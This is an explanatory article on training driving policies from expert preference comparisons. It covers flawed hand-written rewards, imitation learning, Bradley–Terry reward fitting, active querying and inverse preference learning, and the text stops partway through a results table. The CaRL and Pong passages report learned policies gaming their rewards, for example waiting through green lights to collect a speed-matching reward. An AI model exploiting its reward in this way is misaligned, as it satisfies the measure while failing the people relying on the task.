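# Learning driving policies from expert preferences, and the effect of noisy labels

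## Why learn driving from comparisons instead of writing a reward?

Preference learning trains a machine from judgements that one thing is better than another. In automated driving, an expert watches two short drives and picks the better one, and an algorithm uses many of these choices to shape how the car drives. Nobody has to write a formula that scores driving. In the two older approaches, engineers either write such a formula and let the car learn by trial and error in simulation, or record good drivers and train the car to copy them. Both are widely used, and the interest in comparisons comes largely from the ways these older approaches fail.

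### States, actions and rewards

The goal is to train a driving policy, which Di and Shi (2020) describe in *A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy* as a mapping from states (observations of the traffic) to actions (acceleration and steering angle). Many newer policies instead output a planned trajectory for the next few seconds.

Suppose a car is stuck behind a slow lorry on a motorway. The state consists of the car's speed, the gap to the lorry, the lorry's speed and the traffic in the next lane. The relevant actions are staying in lane and pulling out. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state.

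A reward function r(s, a) attaches a number to taking action a in state s. Suppose the reward is 1 for every metre travelled, each time step lasts a second, and the lorry does 15 metres per second. Every second behind the lorry then earns 15. The return is the sum of these rewards over the drive, and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method, searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Most algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

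return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, following the lorry for ever is worth 15 / (1 − 0.9) = 150.

Two more quantities recur throughout this subject. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s when the car follows a given policy from there on. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return when the car first takes action a and only then follows that policy. If s′ is the next state, the two fit together as

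Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V(s′)).

Suppose the policy always stays in its current lane. Behind the lorry, V is 150. In the free lane the car travels at 25 metres per second, so V is 250. Pulling out takes one second at the lorry's speed, so Q(s, pull out) = 15 + 0.9 × 250 = 240. Staying has a value of 150, so pulling out is better by 90.

If we add a penalty of 1,000 for a collision, which also ends the drive, and let p be the chance that pulling out causes one, the Q-value of pulling out becomes 240 − 1,125p. That stays above 150 until p reaches 0.08, so under this reward the car should still pull into the next lane at a 7% risk of a crash.

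### Written rewards and their exchange rates

The fault is easier to see without discounting. A car that crashes once per kilometre gains 1,000 for the distance and loses 1,000 for the crash, so its total is zero, the same as if it had stayed parked. At any lower crash rate, driving scores higher than staying parked. To move the break-even point to one crash per million kilometres, the designer would need a penalty of a billion.

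Published rewards have had the same fault. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers. Their simplest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could calculate the totals for nine of the ten rewards, and the crash scored higher under seven of them. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, adds 1 per metre and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, the crash scores 501 and the parked car scores 0.

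For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues worked out the break-even crash rate. They solved

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

for p, where G is the undiscounted return and p here is the share of trips that succeed, and turned the answer into kilometres per collision. One reward, for crossing an intersection, gives 0.8 for success, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for never moving. That puts p at 0.83 and the break-even point at 0.11 km per collision. The stricter of the two came out at 1.02 km. By the same study's rough estimate, a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about 2,000 times less often than that. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than the drunk teenager's.

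These counts come from a small set of academic papers published between 2017 and 2020. One of the seven failures was a reward for a racing video game, where real-world safety is irrelevant. Knox and colleagues also had to assume several route lengths and speeds, but the rewards failed by such wide margins that I doubt other assumptions would make them pass.

One reason designers keep collision penalties low is that an untrained policy crashes constantly. Under a realistic penalty, the best behavior it can find is to stand still, so it may never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting from a decent policy or raising the penalty gradually as the driving improves.

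Learning difficulty also explains reward shaping, which means adding rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving. Thirteen of the 19 papers used it. One highway reward added 0.5 for each vehicle overtaken and subtracted 0.25 for each lane change, so the car behind the lorry would be rewarded for passing even where passing saved no time. Penalizing lane changes also discourages moving away from somebody who is driving erratically. Eight of the research teams described how they chose such numbers, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained policy looked satisfactory.

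A later example shows how a policy can exploit a shaped reward. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained driving policies in CARLA with an older reward for matching a target speed. The target speed at a red light is zero, so a car waiting there receives the full reward. Some policies learned to stay stopped through the green light and wait for the next red.

The same paper also contains the best evidence that a short written reward can work very well. Its reward is based on the percentage of the route completed, is reduced during lesser violations such as speeding, and ends the drive at a collision. The resulting policy scored 91.3 and 90.6 on two versions of nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, which was the best result for any learned planner at the time. The reward works partly because Jaeger and colleagues designed it to have the same optimum as the benchmark's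 metric, which somebody also had to write by hand. On its published numbers, it would still fail the parking test, because a car that completes half the route and then crashes gets 50 points minus 1 for the collision, while a parked car gets 0. The best possible policy still avoids crashing, since a crash forfeits the reward for the rest of the route.

Some driving rewards are still long sums of terms weighted by hand. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives a reward with nine terms, with coefficients including 3.0 for collisions, 0.0038 for lane centring and 0.000025 for each time step. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) argues that combining the terms into a single total loses their order of priority, and makes the same criticism of rewards that language models draft.

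Some reward terms are hard to define, and better weights would not fix that. Suppose we reward progress by the fraction of the route covered. A taxi that always drops its passenger halfway then scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the others, as Knox and colleagues point out, even though most people would much prefer the second.

### Copying an expert

Imitation learning needs no reward. Engineers record an expert's drives and train the policy to output the action or trajectory the expert chose for each recorded observation. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning, and the survey *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* calls it the dominant approach to training driving policies.

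The best-known weakness of imitating recorded driving is compounding error. A small steering mistake puts the car somewhere the expert never was. The recordings don't cover that situation, so the policy's next output is likely to be worse. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound. If the policy errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert met, the expected number of extra bad steps over T steps can reach T²ε. This is because the chance of a first mistake is about Tε, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 10 bad steps, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't affect later steps.

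Ross and colleagues also showed the effect in a kart-racing game. Adding more laps by a human expert did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because the laps were nearly all alike and the learner could not learn from them how to recover. In their remedy, DAgger, the learner drives and the expert gives the right steering for the situations it gets into. After 15 rounds, the kart stopped falling off. This method requires an expert who stays available and can name the correct action in odd situations.

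The bound above suits discrete choices, but steering and acceleration are continuous. For continuous actions, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that naturally damp small disturbances. For those stable systems, the proof covers smooth, deterministic policies. Policies that commit to several actions at a time or sample from a richer distribution can avoid this growth. Training data that cover enough variation around the expert's path can also prevent it. Modern robot learning already uses several of these methods, so the theorem does not apply to every current planner.

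Imitation has a second weakness, which would remain even if errors never compounded. It measures how far a policy's actions are from the expert's, but this distance carries no information about danger, and the recording doesn't grade the actions the expert didn't take. Suppose the recorded driver stops two metres behind a lorry. A policy that stops two and a half metres too early and one that stops two and a half metres too late have errors of equal size, but the second hits the lorry. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give a milder case in which two trajectories are equally far from the expert's, but one is smooth and the other is full of needless braking. A reward can separate such cases. Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, make this point about hard braking, which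 is mildly bad, and collisions, which are terrible.

### What a comparison adds

Labellers can judge driving directly by comparing two segments, which are short stretches of recorded or simulated driving. The preference label records which segment the labeller judged better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for much later work, using Atari games and simulated robots. Its segments lasted one to two seconds. Labellers could pick either segment, call the two equal or decline to compare them, and they took three to five seconds on average to answer.

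Turning labels into numbers requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Let R(A) be the total reward of segment A, summed over its steps. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

The log-odds of preferring segment A to segment B are R(A) − R(B), where R is a segment's total reward. Suppose the car waits behind the lorry until the next lane is clear in segment A, for a total reward of 2.0, and squeezes out in front of a faster car in segment B, for a total of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts that labellers choose A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82 per cent. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

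In practice, the labels are known and the rewards are not, so an algorithm works backwards, searching for rewards that make the observed labels likely. It may fit an explicit reward model, which is a separate network that scores driving, or it may leave the reward implicit in the policy or its Q-function.

Comparisons can also teach behaviour that demonstrations cannot. The labeller only has to recognise good behaviour, which is often easier than producing it. For example, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, using less than an hour of human time. The clips can come from the policy's own driving, so they can show it drifting towards the verge, which no expert recording does. Christiano and colleagues also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

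The task closest to driving in that paper is Enduro, an Atari racing game. Random exploration seldom gets past another car, so the game's score gives a learner little feedback. Labellers tended to favour any progress towards passing, and the policy trained on their labels beat a standard algorithm trained on the real score. Another policy learned from about 1,300 of the researchers' own comparisons to keep level with other cars, which the game does not reward. These results come from a video game, so they are weak evidence about driving in traffic.

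A comparison does not identify the right action, and both clips may be bad. A plain choice between two clips also gives at most one bit of information, whereas a two-second recording at ten steps per second gives twenty expert actions. Palan (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, calls learning a robot's reward from preferences alone very inefficient for this reason, and uses demonstrations to get a rough reward before asking any questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) follows the same order.

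Labellers can judge only what the clip shows. Christiano and colleagues dropped the penalty on motor torque from their robot tasks because a person watching cannot see torque. In driving, the quantity labellers cannot see is often risk, because two seconds of tailgating and two seconds at a safe distance both end without a crash. Labelling errors add to this problem.

The formula doesn't determine the absolute level of the reward, because it uses only the difference between the two totals, and adding the same amount to both changes nothing. The size of that difference is inferred from how often labellers disagree. If they all choose the uneventful clip over the crash every time, the best-fitting difference grows without limit, and the labels don't determine how many metres of progress would offset a crash. Estimating this trade-off, which the written rewards got wrong, requires pairs in which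 one clip has more progress but also more risk, and the choice is close enough for people to hesitate. Nobody can check a learned driving reward against the true one, because the true one is unknown. Knox and colleagues recommend putting learned rewards through the tests they used on written ones, including the comparison between a crash and a parked car.

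## How is a driving reward learned from comparisons?

The most direct way to use preference labels is to fit an explicit reward model to them, then have a planner or a reinforcement learner search for the driving that scores highest under that model. The search works the same way whether an engineer wrote the reward or an algorithm fitted it, so only the fitting is new. Because each label carries little information, much of the research is about how to fit the reward model with few labels.

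### Fitting the weights

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, learned driving rewards this way in a two-dimensional simulator with one other car. Their reward is a weighted sum of five features, which are numbers that hand-written formulas compute at each time step. The features measure closeness to the edge of the road, position within the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading relative to the road, and closeness to the other car. The last one is a bell curve stretched lengthwise, so a gap of three metres ahead counts as more dangerous than three metres to the side. If Φ is the list of feature values summed over a segment, the segment's total reward is

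R = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + w₅Φ₅.

An engineer has already chosen which features count toward the reward, and the labels determine only their relative weights, w. Doubling every weight would not change how the segments rank, so the method considers only weight vectors of length 1 or less.

The method starts with a uniform probability distribution over all such weight vectors w. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each w by the chance, under the Bradley–Terry model, that a person with those weights would have given that answer.

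Consider again the car behind the lorry, using two features, progress and clearance from other cars. The car waits for a gap in segment A and squeezes out in front of a faster car in segment B. Suppose A has 1 unit less progress than B but 2 units more clearance. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that only three weight vectors are possible and all are equally likely at first. The labeller picks A.

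| Weights (progress, clearance) | R(A) − R(B) | Chance of picking A | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| (0, 1) | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last column is the product of the two columns before it, rescaled to add up to 1. The average weight on clearance rises from 0.53 to 0.71, and the average weight on progress falls from 0.60 to 0.43. The vector that ignores clearance keeps a 15% probability, because someone who cared only about progress would still pick A about a quarter of the time. The real method does the same calculation with five weights and a large random sample of candidate vectors.

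### Choosing the next pair

Some pairs teach more than others. In the example, the average chance of picking A before the answer is 0.58, so nobody can be sure what the labeller will say. If A instead had 2 units more of both progress and clearance, all three weight vectors would favour it, and the average chance would be 0.90. The likely answer would then change very little. Sadigh and colleagues give each pair the score

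min(average chance of A, average chance of B)

and show the labeller the pair with the highest score. They call this volume removal, because the score is the share of the probability that even the less informative answer would remove. The uncertain pair scores 0.42 and the obvious one 0.10.

The rule gives two identical clips the maximum score of 0.5, because each has a 50% chance of being preferred under every possible w, even though the answer carries no information about w. Later work therefore often maximises the expected information in the answer.

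An optimiser builds each pair from scratch, choosing the starting positions, the other car's manoeuvre and two trajectories of five time steps each. It can therefore produce situations that recorded driving rarely contains, such as a choice between two bad outcomes. In her doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) shows that, ignoring sampling and optimisation errors, the method removes at least a fraction 1 − ε of the probability that the best possible strategy would remove, if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. Reaching 95% therefore takes about three times as many questions.

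In simulation, an artificial labeller with known weights answered every question without error. The learned weights came closer to the true ones than they did when the method picked scenarios at random or searched a fixed list of pairs. Both differences were highly significant (t = 122 and t = 35, each with 1,999 degrees of freedom), but these statistics don't measure how many questions the method saves.

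In the test with people, each participant answered ten questions, and the weights started from a reference distribution instead of a uniform one. Participants then rated driving under their learned weights and under two altered versions. They preferred the learned weights, but these were very similar for most participants. The good ratings may therefore be due more to the starting distribution than to the ten answers.

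### Asking in batches

In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) found that computing one question at a time took an average of 79.2 seconds per question on the driving task, or 3.3 hours of waiting over 150 questions. They cut this to about 5.5 seconds per question, or 14 minutes in total, by computing ten questions at once. Part of the speedup came from drawing 500,000 candidate pairs in advance.

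The ten highest-scoring pairs tend to be near copies of each other. The best of the four selection rules tested starts with the 200 highest-scoring pairs, then repeatedly finds the two most similar pairs and discards the less informative one until ten remain. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik and Sadigh, 2024) later used determinantal point processes, probability distributions that favour varied sets.

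Choosing questions in batches of ten takes more questions overall, because the algorithm can't use the first answer when it chooses the other nine. On a simple test system, choosing one question at a time reached the true weights with fewer answers. The theoretical guarantee also weakens by a factor of ten, since the proof assumes that nine of the ten questions contribute nothing.

Ten people then answered 150 driving questions each. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving in a scenario with a fixed speed, where the planner controlled only the steering. Eight people's reward weights were similar. Of the other two, one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other mistook some collisions for near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. The second person may have had ordinary preferences and misjudged the clips, but the fitted reward has a smaller penalty for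 crashing.

### Learning the features too

A weighted sum can't account for anything its features leave out. Stanford ILIAD's *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) calls the weighted sum a mild assumption, because a neural network could supply the features. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) instead replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible function of hand-designed features.

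*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) kept four hand-written driving features and added a fifth that a small neural network learned from each person's answers. The network's inputs were the car's sideways position, heading and speed, and its distance to the other car. Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs, of which 70 were used to train the network and 30 to choose among 40 training runs. All the drivers then judged the same 75 test pairs. The fifth feature improved predictions of these answers by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers.

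The learned feature also made the rewards more personal. With the hand-written features alone, the best trajectory was almost identical for everyone except one driver, who had often chosen clips of a car going backwards. With the learned feature, the trajectories varied between people, and 14 of the 15 stayed on the road and avoided the other car. The exception was for the driver whose answers the learned feature had not helped predict. The hand-written features had already predicted this person's answers better than anyone else's, so the added network had little left to learn and made the driving worse.

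Katz and colleagues also changed how they chose questions. The most informative pairs can be absurd. In one, the labeller had to choose between a car that repeatedly hit its neighbour and a car that left the road and reversed. Katz and colleagues instead picked two plausible weight vectors that were far apart and showed the best trajectory under each. These clips look like driving, which probably makes the answers more meaningful.

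### Asking during the drive

In all of these experiments, people answered before the car drove. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, instead asked people questions during the drive, on a simulated highway where the car can move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. They first trained Q-functions for many different sets of preferences about lane, speed, acceleration and following distance. Each answer then only changes how probable each set is, so the Q-functions don't need retraining. They modelled the log-odds of a person choosing an action as depending on its Q-value, and so assumed that people judge an action by its consequences.

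The car should ask only when the answer is likely to improve its next action. Suppose it is stuck behind a slower car, and its passenger is equally likely to be bold or cautious. For a bold passenger, overtaking has a Q-value of 10 and slowing down has 4. For a cautious one, the values are 2 and 8. If the car doesn't ask, either action has an average Q-value of 6. If it gets a reliable answer, it can choose the better action for that passenger and get 10 or 8, which averages 9. Asking therefore adds 3, and the car asks when this gain exceeds a threshold that the designer sets. This calculation follows the paper's verbal description rather than its printed formula, which takes the best action for each type of passenger before averaging and would therefore give every question a value of zero.

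Twenty-two people tried this method and two alternatives over five drives each. One alternative queried them at random moments, and the other queried them when the Q-values were most uncertain.

| | Value of the answer | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Deviation from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| "The car drove in the way I wanted" (out of 7) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

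The new method beat random questions significantly on all five of the participants' ratings, but beat the uncertainty method significantly on only one, whether the car asked at important points. Myers and colleagues also assume that people answer instantly, which they accept may not hold in city traffic. At 25 metres per second, a car covers 75 to 125 metres in the three to five seconds that Christiano's labellers needed for a comparison.

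### Neural reward models

Christiano and colleagues did away with hand-written features in their Atari and robot tasks. Their reward model is a neural network that takes in an observation and an action and outputs a reward. Adding up its outputs over a segment gives R, and training minimises

loss = −log P(the segment that the labeller preferred).

If the model gives one segment an 82% chance of being preferred, the loss is 0.2 if the labeller agrees and 1.7 if not. The gradient with respect to the difference between the segments' total rewards is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice, so it is about four and a half times as large when the labeller disagrees.

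The two stages run at the same time. The policy acts, labellers compare clips of its recent behaviour, the reward network trains on the growing set of labels, and the policy continues to learn from the updated reward. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks on different samples of the labels and asked labellers to compare the pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed most.

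A network has far more to learn than a reward with four or five weights, so it needs more labelled comparisons. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the American minimum wage. Their labellers were watching games and simple robots, and an expert's judgement of traffic would cost more.

### Where the two stages come apart

Errors in the reward accumulate in the Q-function. If the fitted reward is wrong by up to e at each time step, the Q-values can be wrong by as much as e + γe + γ²e + …, which equals e / (1 − γ), or 10e when γ is 0.9. In the lorry example, pulling out has a Q-value of 240 and staying has 150. If the model scored every second of staying 4.5 too high and every second after the decision to pull out 4.5 too low, both values would become 195 and the advantage of pulling out would disappear. Random errors partly cancel, but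 optimisation favours driving that the model scores too high.

Sadigh's thesis shows that a small error in a learned reward can make a car's plan unsafe. Sadigh used the reward for a different purpose, to predict what another driver would do, and the autonomous car planned around the prediction. If the learned total reward can be wrong by up to δ, the other driver might choose any behaviour that scores within 2δ of the predicted best, because the best may be overrated by δ and the alternative underrated by δ. Sadigh searched this range for the behaviour that was worst for the autonomous car. The car's plan stopped being safe at δ = 0.11 in a lane change and at δ = 0.025 at an intersection. She estimated δ to be 0.1 from 100 comparisons, so the plan would have been safe in the lane change but unsafe at the intersection.

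Many reinforcement learners already train a policy and a Q-function together, and a neural reward model adds at least one more network, or several if the designers want to measure disagreement among reward networks. Whenever new labels change the reward, the Q-function still contains values based on the old reward and needs further training.

It is also hard to know when to stop training the reward. The loss measures agreement with labels on existing clips, but the policy will later produce driving that nobody has labelled. When Christiano and colleagues trained the reward only on clips from early in training, a policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. Holding back some labels as a check helps only if there are enough of them. Katz and colleagues held back 30 comparisons for each driver, and on a set that small, a reward model that is right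 80% of the time will typically score anywhere between 73% and 87%. Inverse preference learning has no separate reward network, but somebody still has to decide when to stop training the Q-function.

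## How does inverse preference learning recover a reward and a policy together?

Inverse preference learning (IPL) trains a Q-function directly on preference labels and computes the reward from it. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) starts from the fact that, for a fixed policy, the Q-function and the reward contain the same information, so a method that fits a reward network and then a Q-function learns that information twice.

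### From Q-values back to rewards

A Q-value is the reward for an action plus the discounted value of the next state. Moving the second part to the other side gives

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected V(s′)).

Researchers call this calculation the inverse Bellman operator, because the Bellman equation normally runs from rewards to Q-values.

In the earlier example of the car behind the lorry, γ is 0.9 and the reward is 1 per metre. Pulling out had a Q-value of 240 and led to a lane with a value of 250, so its reward is 240 − 0.9 × 250 = 15. Staying had a Q-value of 150 and led to a state with a value of 150, so its reward is 150 − 0.9 × 150 = 15. Both rewards are correct because the car covers 15 metres in that second either way. The advantage of pulling out comes entirely from the driving afterwards.

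These values are for a car that always stays in its lane after the first action. If we keep the same two Q-values but assume that the car always pulls out when it is behind the lorry, that state is worth 240, and the reward for staying becomes 150 − 0.9 × 240 = −66. The same Q-values imply different rewards under different policies, so we have to fix the policy before we can calculate the rewards.

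Once it is fixed, the match is one-to-one. Let r and Q be lists with one entry for every pair of state and action, and let P be the table of probabilities that one pair follows another under the policy. The formula above becomes r = (I − γP)Q, where I is the identity matrix, and solving it for Q gives

Q = r + γPr + γ²P²r + …

This sum converges because γ is below 1, so each reward corresponds to exactly one Q-function, and vice versa. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) proved this for "soft" Q-functions, which include a bonus for varied actions, and used the result to learn from demonstrations. Hejna and Sadigh extended the proof to ordinary Q-functions and applied it to comparisons.

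### Fitting the Q-function to labels

IPL puts the implied reward into the Bradley–Terry model. The total reward of segment A becomes

R(A) = sum over the steps of [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁)],

and the loss is the same as for a neural reward model, but here the gradient changes the Q-function.

Suppose each segment lasts one step. The car keeps its gap to the vehicle ahead in one segment and closes up in the other.

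| | Q-value | Value of next state | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the gap | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 − 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.10 |
| Closing up | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.15 |

The difference is 0.95, so the model predicts that a labeller prefers keeping the gap with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.95)), or about 0.72. Comparing the Q-values directly would give only 0.62. Of the Q-value of 1.5 for closing up, 1.35 comes from driving after the clip ends. The subtraction removes this part because the labeller is supposed to judge only the clip.

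Like most explicit reward models, IPL follows the Bradley–Terry model in assuming that labellers compare clips only by the rewards within them. Labellers may also consider what could happen next. Somebody who dislikes tailgating is probably thinking of the crash that could follow, and Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh assumed this kind of foresight when they modelled people's answers with Q-values.

If the labeller preferred keeping the gap, the gradient pushes the two Q-values apart in proportion to 1 − 0.72. With a step size of 1, they move to 2.28 and 1.22. The implied rewards become 1.38 and −0.13, and the predicted probability rises to 0.82.

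### Updating the values and extracting the policy

To produce a good policy, IPL must fit the labels and also make V describe the best available policy. The implied reward depends on V, so if V describes a bad driver, a Q-function can fit every label and still be that driver's Q-function. IPL takes the update for V from an existing reinforcement learning algorithm.

Hejna and Sadigh mostly used implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm, meaning it learns from a fixed set of recordings without any new driving. It fits V to the Q-values of recorded actions using a squared error weighted by 0.7 when Q is above V and 0.3 when Q is below. For two equally common actions with Q-values of 2.0 and 1.0, V is 1.7, compared with an ordinary average of 1.5. V is therefore closer to the values of the better actions, and the algorithm never has to estimate the value of an action that isn't in the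 recordings.

Alternating the Q and V updates lets a judgement about one moment affect earlier ones. Suppose the value of the state in which the car chooses its gap rises by 0.2. The implied reward of the action that led there then falls by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, without any new label. If the earlier reward fitted the labels well, the next Q update has to raise that action's Q-value by 0.18 to restore that reward.

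The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, each weighted by exp(β(Q − V)), where β controls how much more weight better actions get. With β = 3, which Hejna and Sadigh used for walking robots, the action with a Q-value of 2.0 has a weight of exp(0.9) = 2.5 and the action with a Q-value of 1.0 has a weight of exp(−2.1) = 0.12, so the better action counts about 20 times as much. Designers can extract the policy once Q and V have settled, although Hejna and Sadigh updated it throughout training to follow its progress.

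Only the preference loss requires labels. The V and policy updates can also use unlabelled recordings, and each training step in the main experiments used 8 labelled pairs and 256 unlabelled time steps. This would suit driving, where recordings are plentiful but expert judgements are scarce. One version of IPL reduces to direct preference optimization (DPO) when each segment is a single choice, both choices start from the same situation, and there is no next state. DPO trains the policy on comparisons without a separate Q-function.

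### Why the reward needs a penalty

Adding a constant c to every reward leaves a comparison between equally long segments unchanged. In a task that never ends, it raises every Q-value by c + 0.9c + 0.81c + …, which is 10c. If c is 1, the Q-values in the example become 12.0 and 11.5, and the next states are worth 11.0 and 11.5. The implied rewards become 2.1 and 1.15, which are still 0.95 apart, so the predicted probability is still 0.72.

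This is a problem for training as well as interpretation. Many reinforcement learning algorithms improve the policy in rounds, and the Q-values rise with each round until they reach the best achievable ones. If the implied rewards drift upwards at the same time, the target keeps moving and training may never reach it. Hejna and Sadigh therefore add a regulariser, a penalty on large implied rewards:

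total loss = preference loss + λ × average of r(s, a)².

Of all the shifted versions of the example, the one with rewards of 0.475 and −0.475 has the smallest penalty, so the penalty removes the free constant. It also discourages rewards that change abruptly. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Hejna and Sadigh note that the inverse Bellman operator would allow a reward to change from −100 to 100 after a tiny change in state and action. Designers of explicit reward models often squash or normalise the network's output, but neither technique works on a reward that exists only as a difference between Q and V.

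When labellers all agree that a crash is worse than an uneventful clip, their labels put no limit on the difference in reward between the two. The penalty does limit it, so the designer's choice of λ helps to set how bad a crash is, even though comparisons were supposed to remove the need to choose such numbers. For a single pair of one-step clips, minimising the total loss gives a difference of about 1.0 when λ is 0.5 and about 2.6 when λ is 0.05.

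The free constant c also does more harm in driving than in a task that never ends. If a crash ends the drive, the Q-value of an action that causes one contains c only once, while the Q-value of carrying on contains it ten times. Setting c to −1 therefore makes crashing better by 9 relative to carrying on, and comparisons between equally long clips cannot reveal the change. Explicit reward models have the same ambiguity. In IPL, the regulariser resolves it by centring the rewards near zero over the recorded data, without using the labeller's view of crashes.

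### The convergence theorem

Hejna and Sadigh prove that IPL converges to the optimal policy for r*, the reward that minimises the preference loss plus the penalty. The proof assumes that the reinforcement learning algorithm IPL uses converges to the optimal policy for a fixed reward, and that the total loss is strictly convex, so that it has a single lowest point. It covers the tabular case, in which Q is a table with a separate entry for each pair of state and action.

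For any fixed policy, rewards and Q-functions match one-to-one, so minimising the loss over Q-functions gives one whose implied reward is r*, whatever the policy. If the policy is then improved and the loss minimised again, the implied reward is still r*, but the Q-function belongs to a better policy, so its values are at least as high as before. Repeating these two steps leads to the optimal Q-function for r*.

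The squared penalty satisfies the convexity condition in the tabular case. Without the penalty, the loss can be flat in directions that the labels don't measure, such as adding a constant to every reward. The penalty curves the loss upwards in all these directions, as long as it covers every state and action, including those that don't appear in any recording.

The practical algorithm meets few of these conditions. It uses neural networks, takes one small step on each loss in turn, and penalises rewards only on recorded data. With a weight of 0.7, V also settles below the best action's value, as in the example where V was 1.7 and the better action was worth 2.0. Even in the tabular case, the theorem shows only that IPL converges to the optimal policy for the reward that best fits the labels and the penalty, which will be the wrong reward if the labels are wrong.

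### In what sense IPL recovers the reward

Q and r match one-to-one, so they are two ways of writing the same thing. The labels still don't determine the labeller's true reward, because many rewards predict the same labels.

The best direct check of the recovered reward comes from learning from demonstrations. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Garg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the rewards implied by their Q-function and the true ones. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the correlation, so this result doesn't show whether the implied rewards have the right level.

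Garg and colleagues acknowledge another limit: the recovered reward depends on how the environment behaves. Suppose IPL trains on dry roads and its Q-function is then used to compute rewards on wet ones. The stored Q-value of keeping the gap is still 2.0, but the car now skids into bad states more often, so the average value of the next state falls from 1.0 to 0.5. The implied reward rises from 1.1 to 1.55, although the preference for keeping the gap hasn't changed. A separate reward model that scores the state and action directly would assign the same reward on both roads. Garg and colleagues suggest fitting one to the trained Q-function as future work.

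Other drivers add a further complication because they partly determine the next state. Suppose pulling out has a Q-value of 10, and the next state is worth 12 if the driver behind makes room and 8 if not, with equal chances. The correct reward is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. A clip records only one outcome, so its implied reward is −0.8 if the driver makes room and 2.8 if not. These errors average out over many clips, but each label concerns a particular clip, and a labeller would probably prefer the one where the driver makes room, even though its implied reward is lower.

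### Tests on simulated robots

Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL on eight datasets of recorded robot movement with human preference labels. Four datasets show simulated legged robots, and four show a robot arm lifting a cube or moving a can. Each segment lasted 50 or 100 time steps. In the table, all three methods use IQL and differ only in where the reward comes from. The table gives average scores and standard deviations over five training runs, and higher scores are better.

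| Task and source of recordings | Labels | True reward | Explicit reward model | IPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, throughout training | 500 | 83.1 ± 15.8 | 70.2 ± 35.0 | 73.6 ± 6.7 |
| Hopper, end of training | 100 | 73.6 ± 41.5 | 103.0 ± 5.6 | 74.5 ± 10.1 |
| Walker, throughout training | 500 | 73.1 ± 8.1 | 68.8 ± 5.6 | 59.9 ± 5.1 |
| Walker, end of training | 100 | 107.8 ± 2.2 | 109.1 ± 1.3 | 108.5 ± 0.6 |
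| Lifting, skilled operators | 100 | 96.8 ± 1.8 | 98.8 ± 2.3 | 97.6 ± 2.9 |
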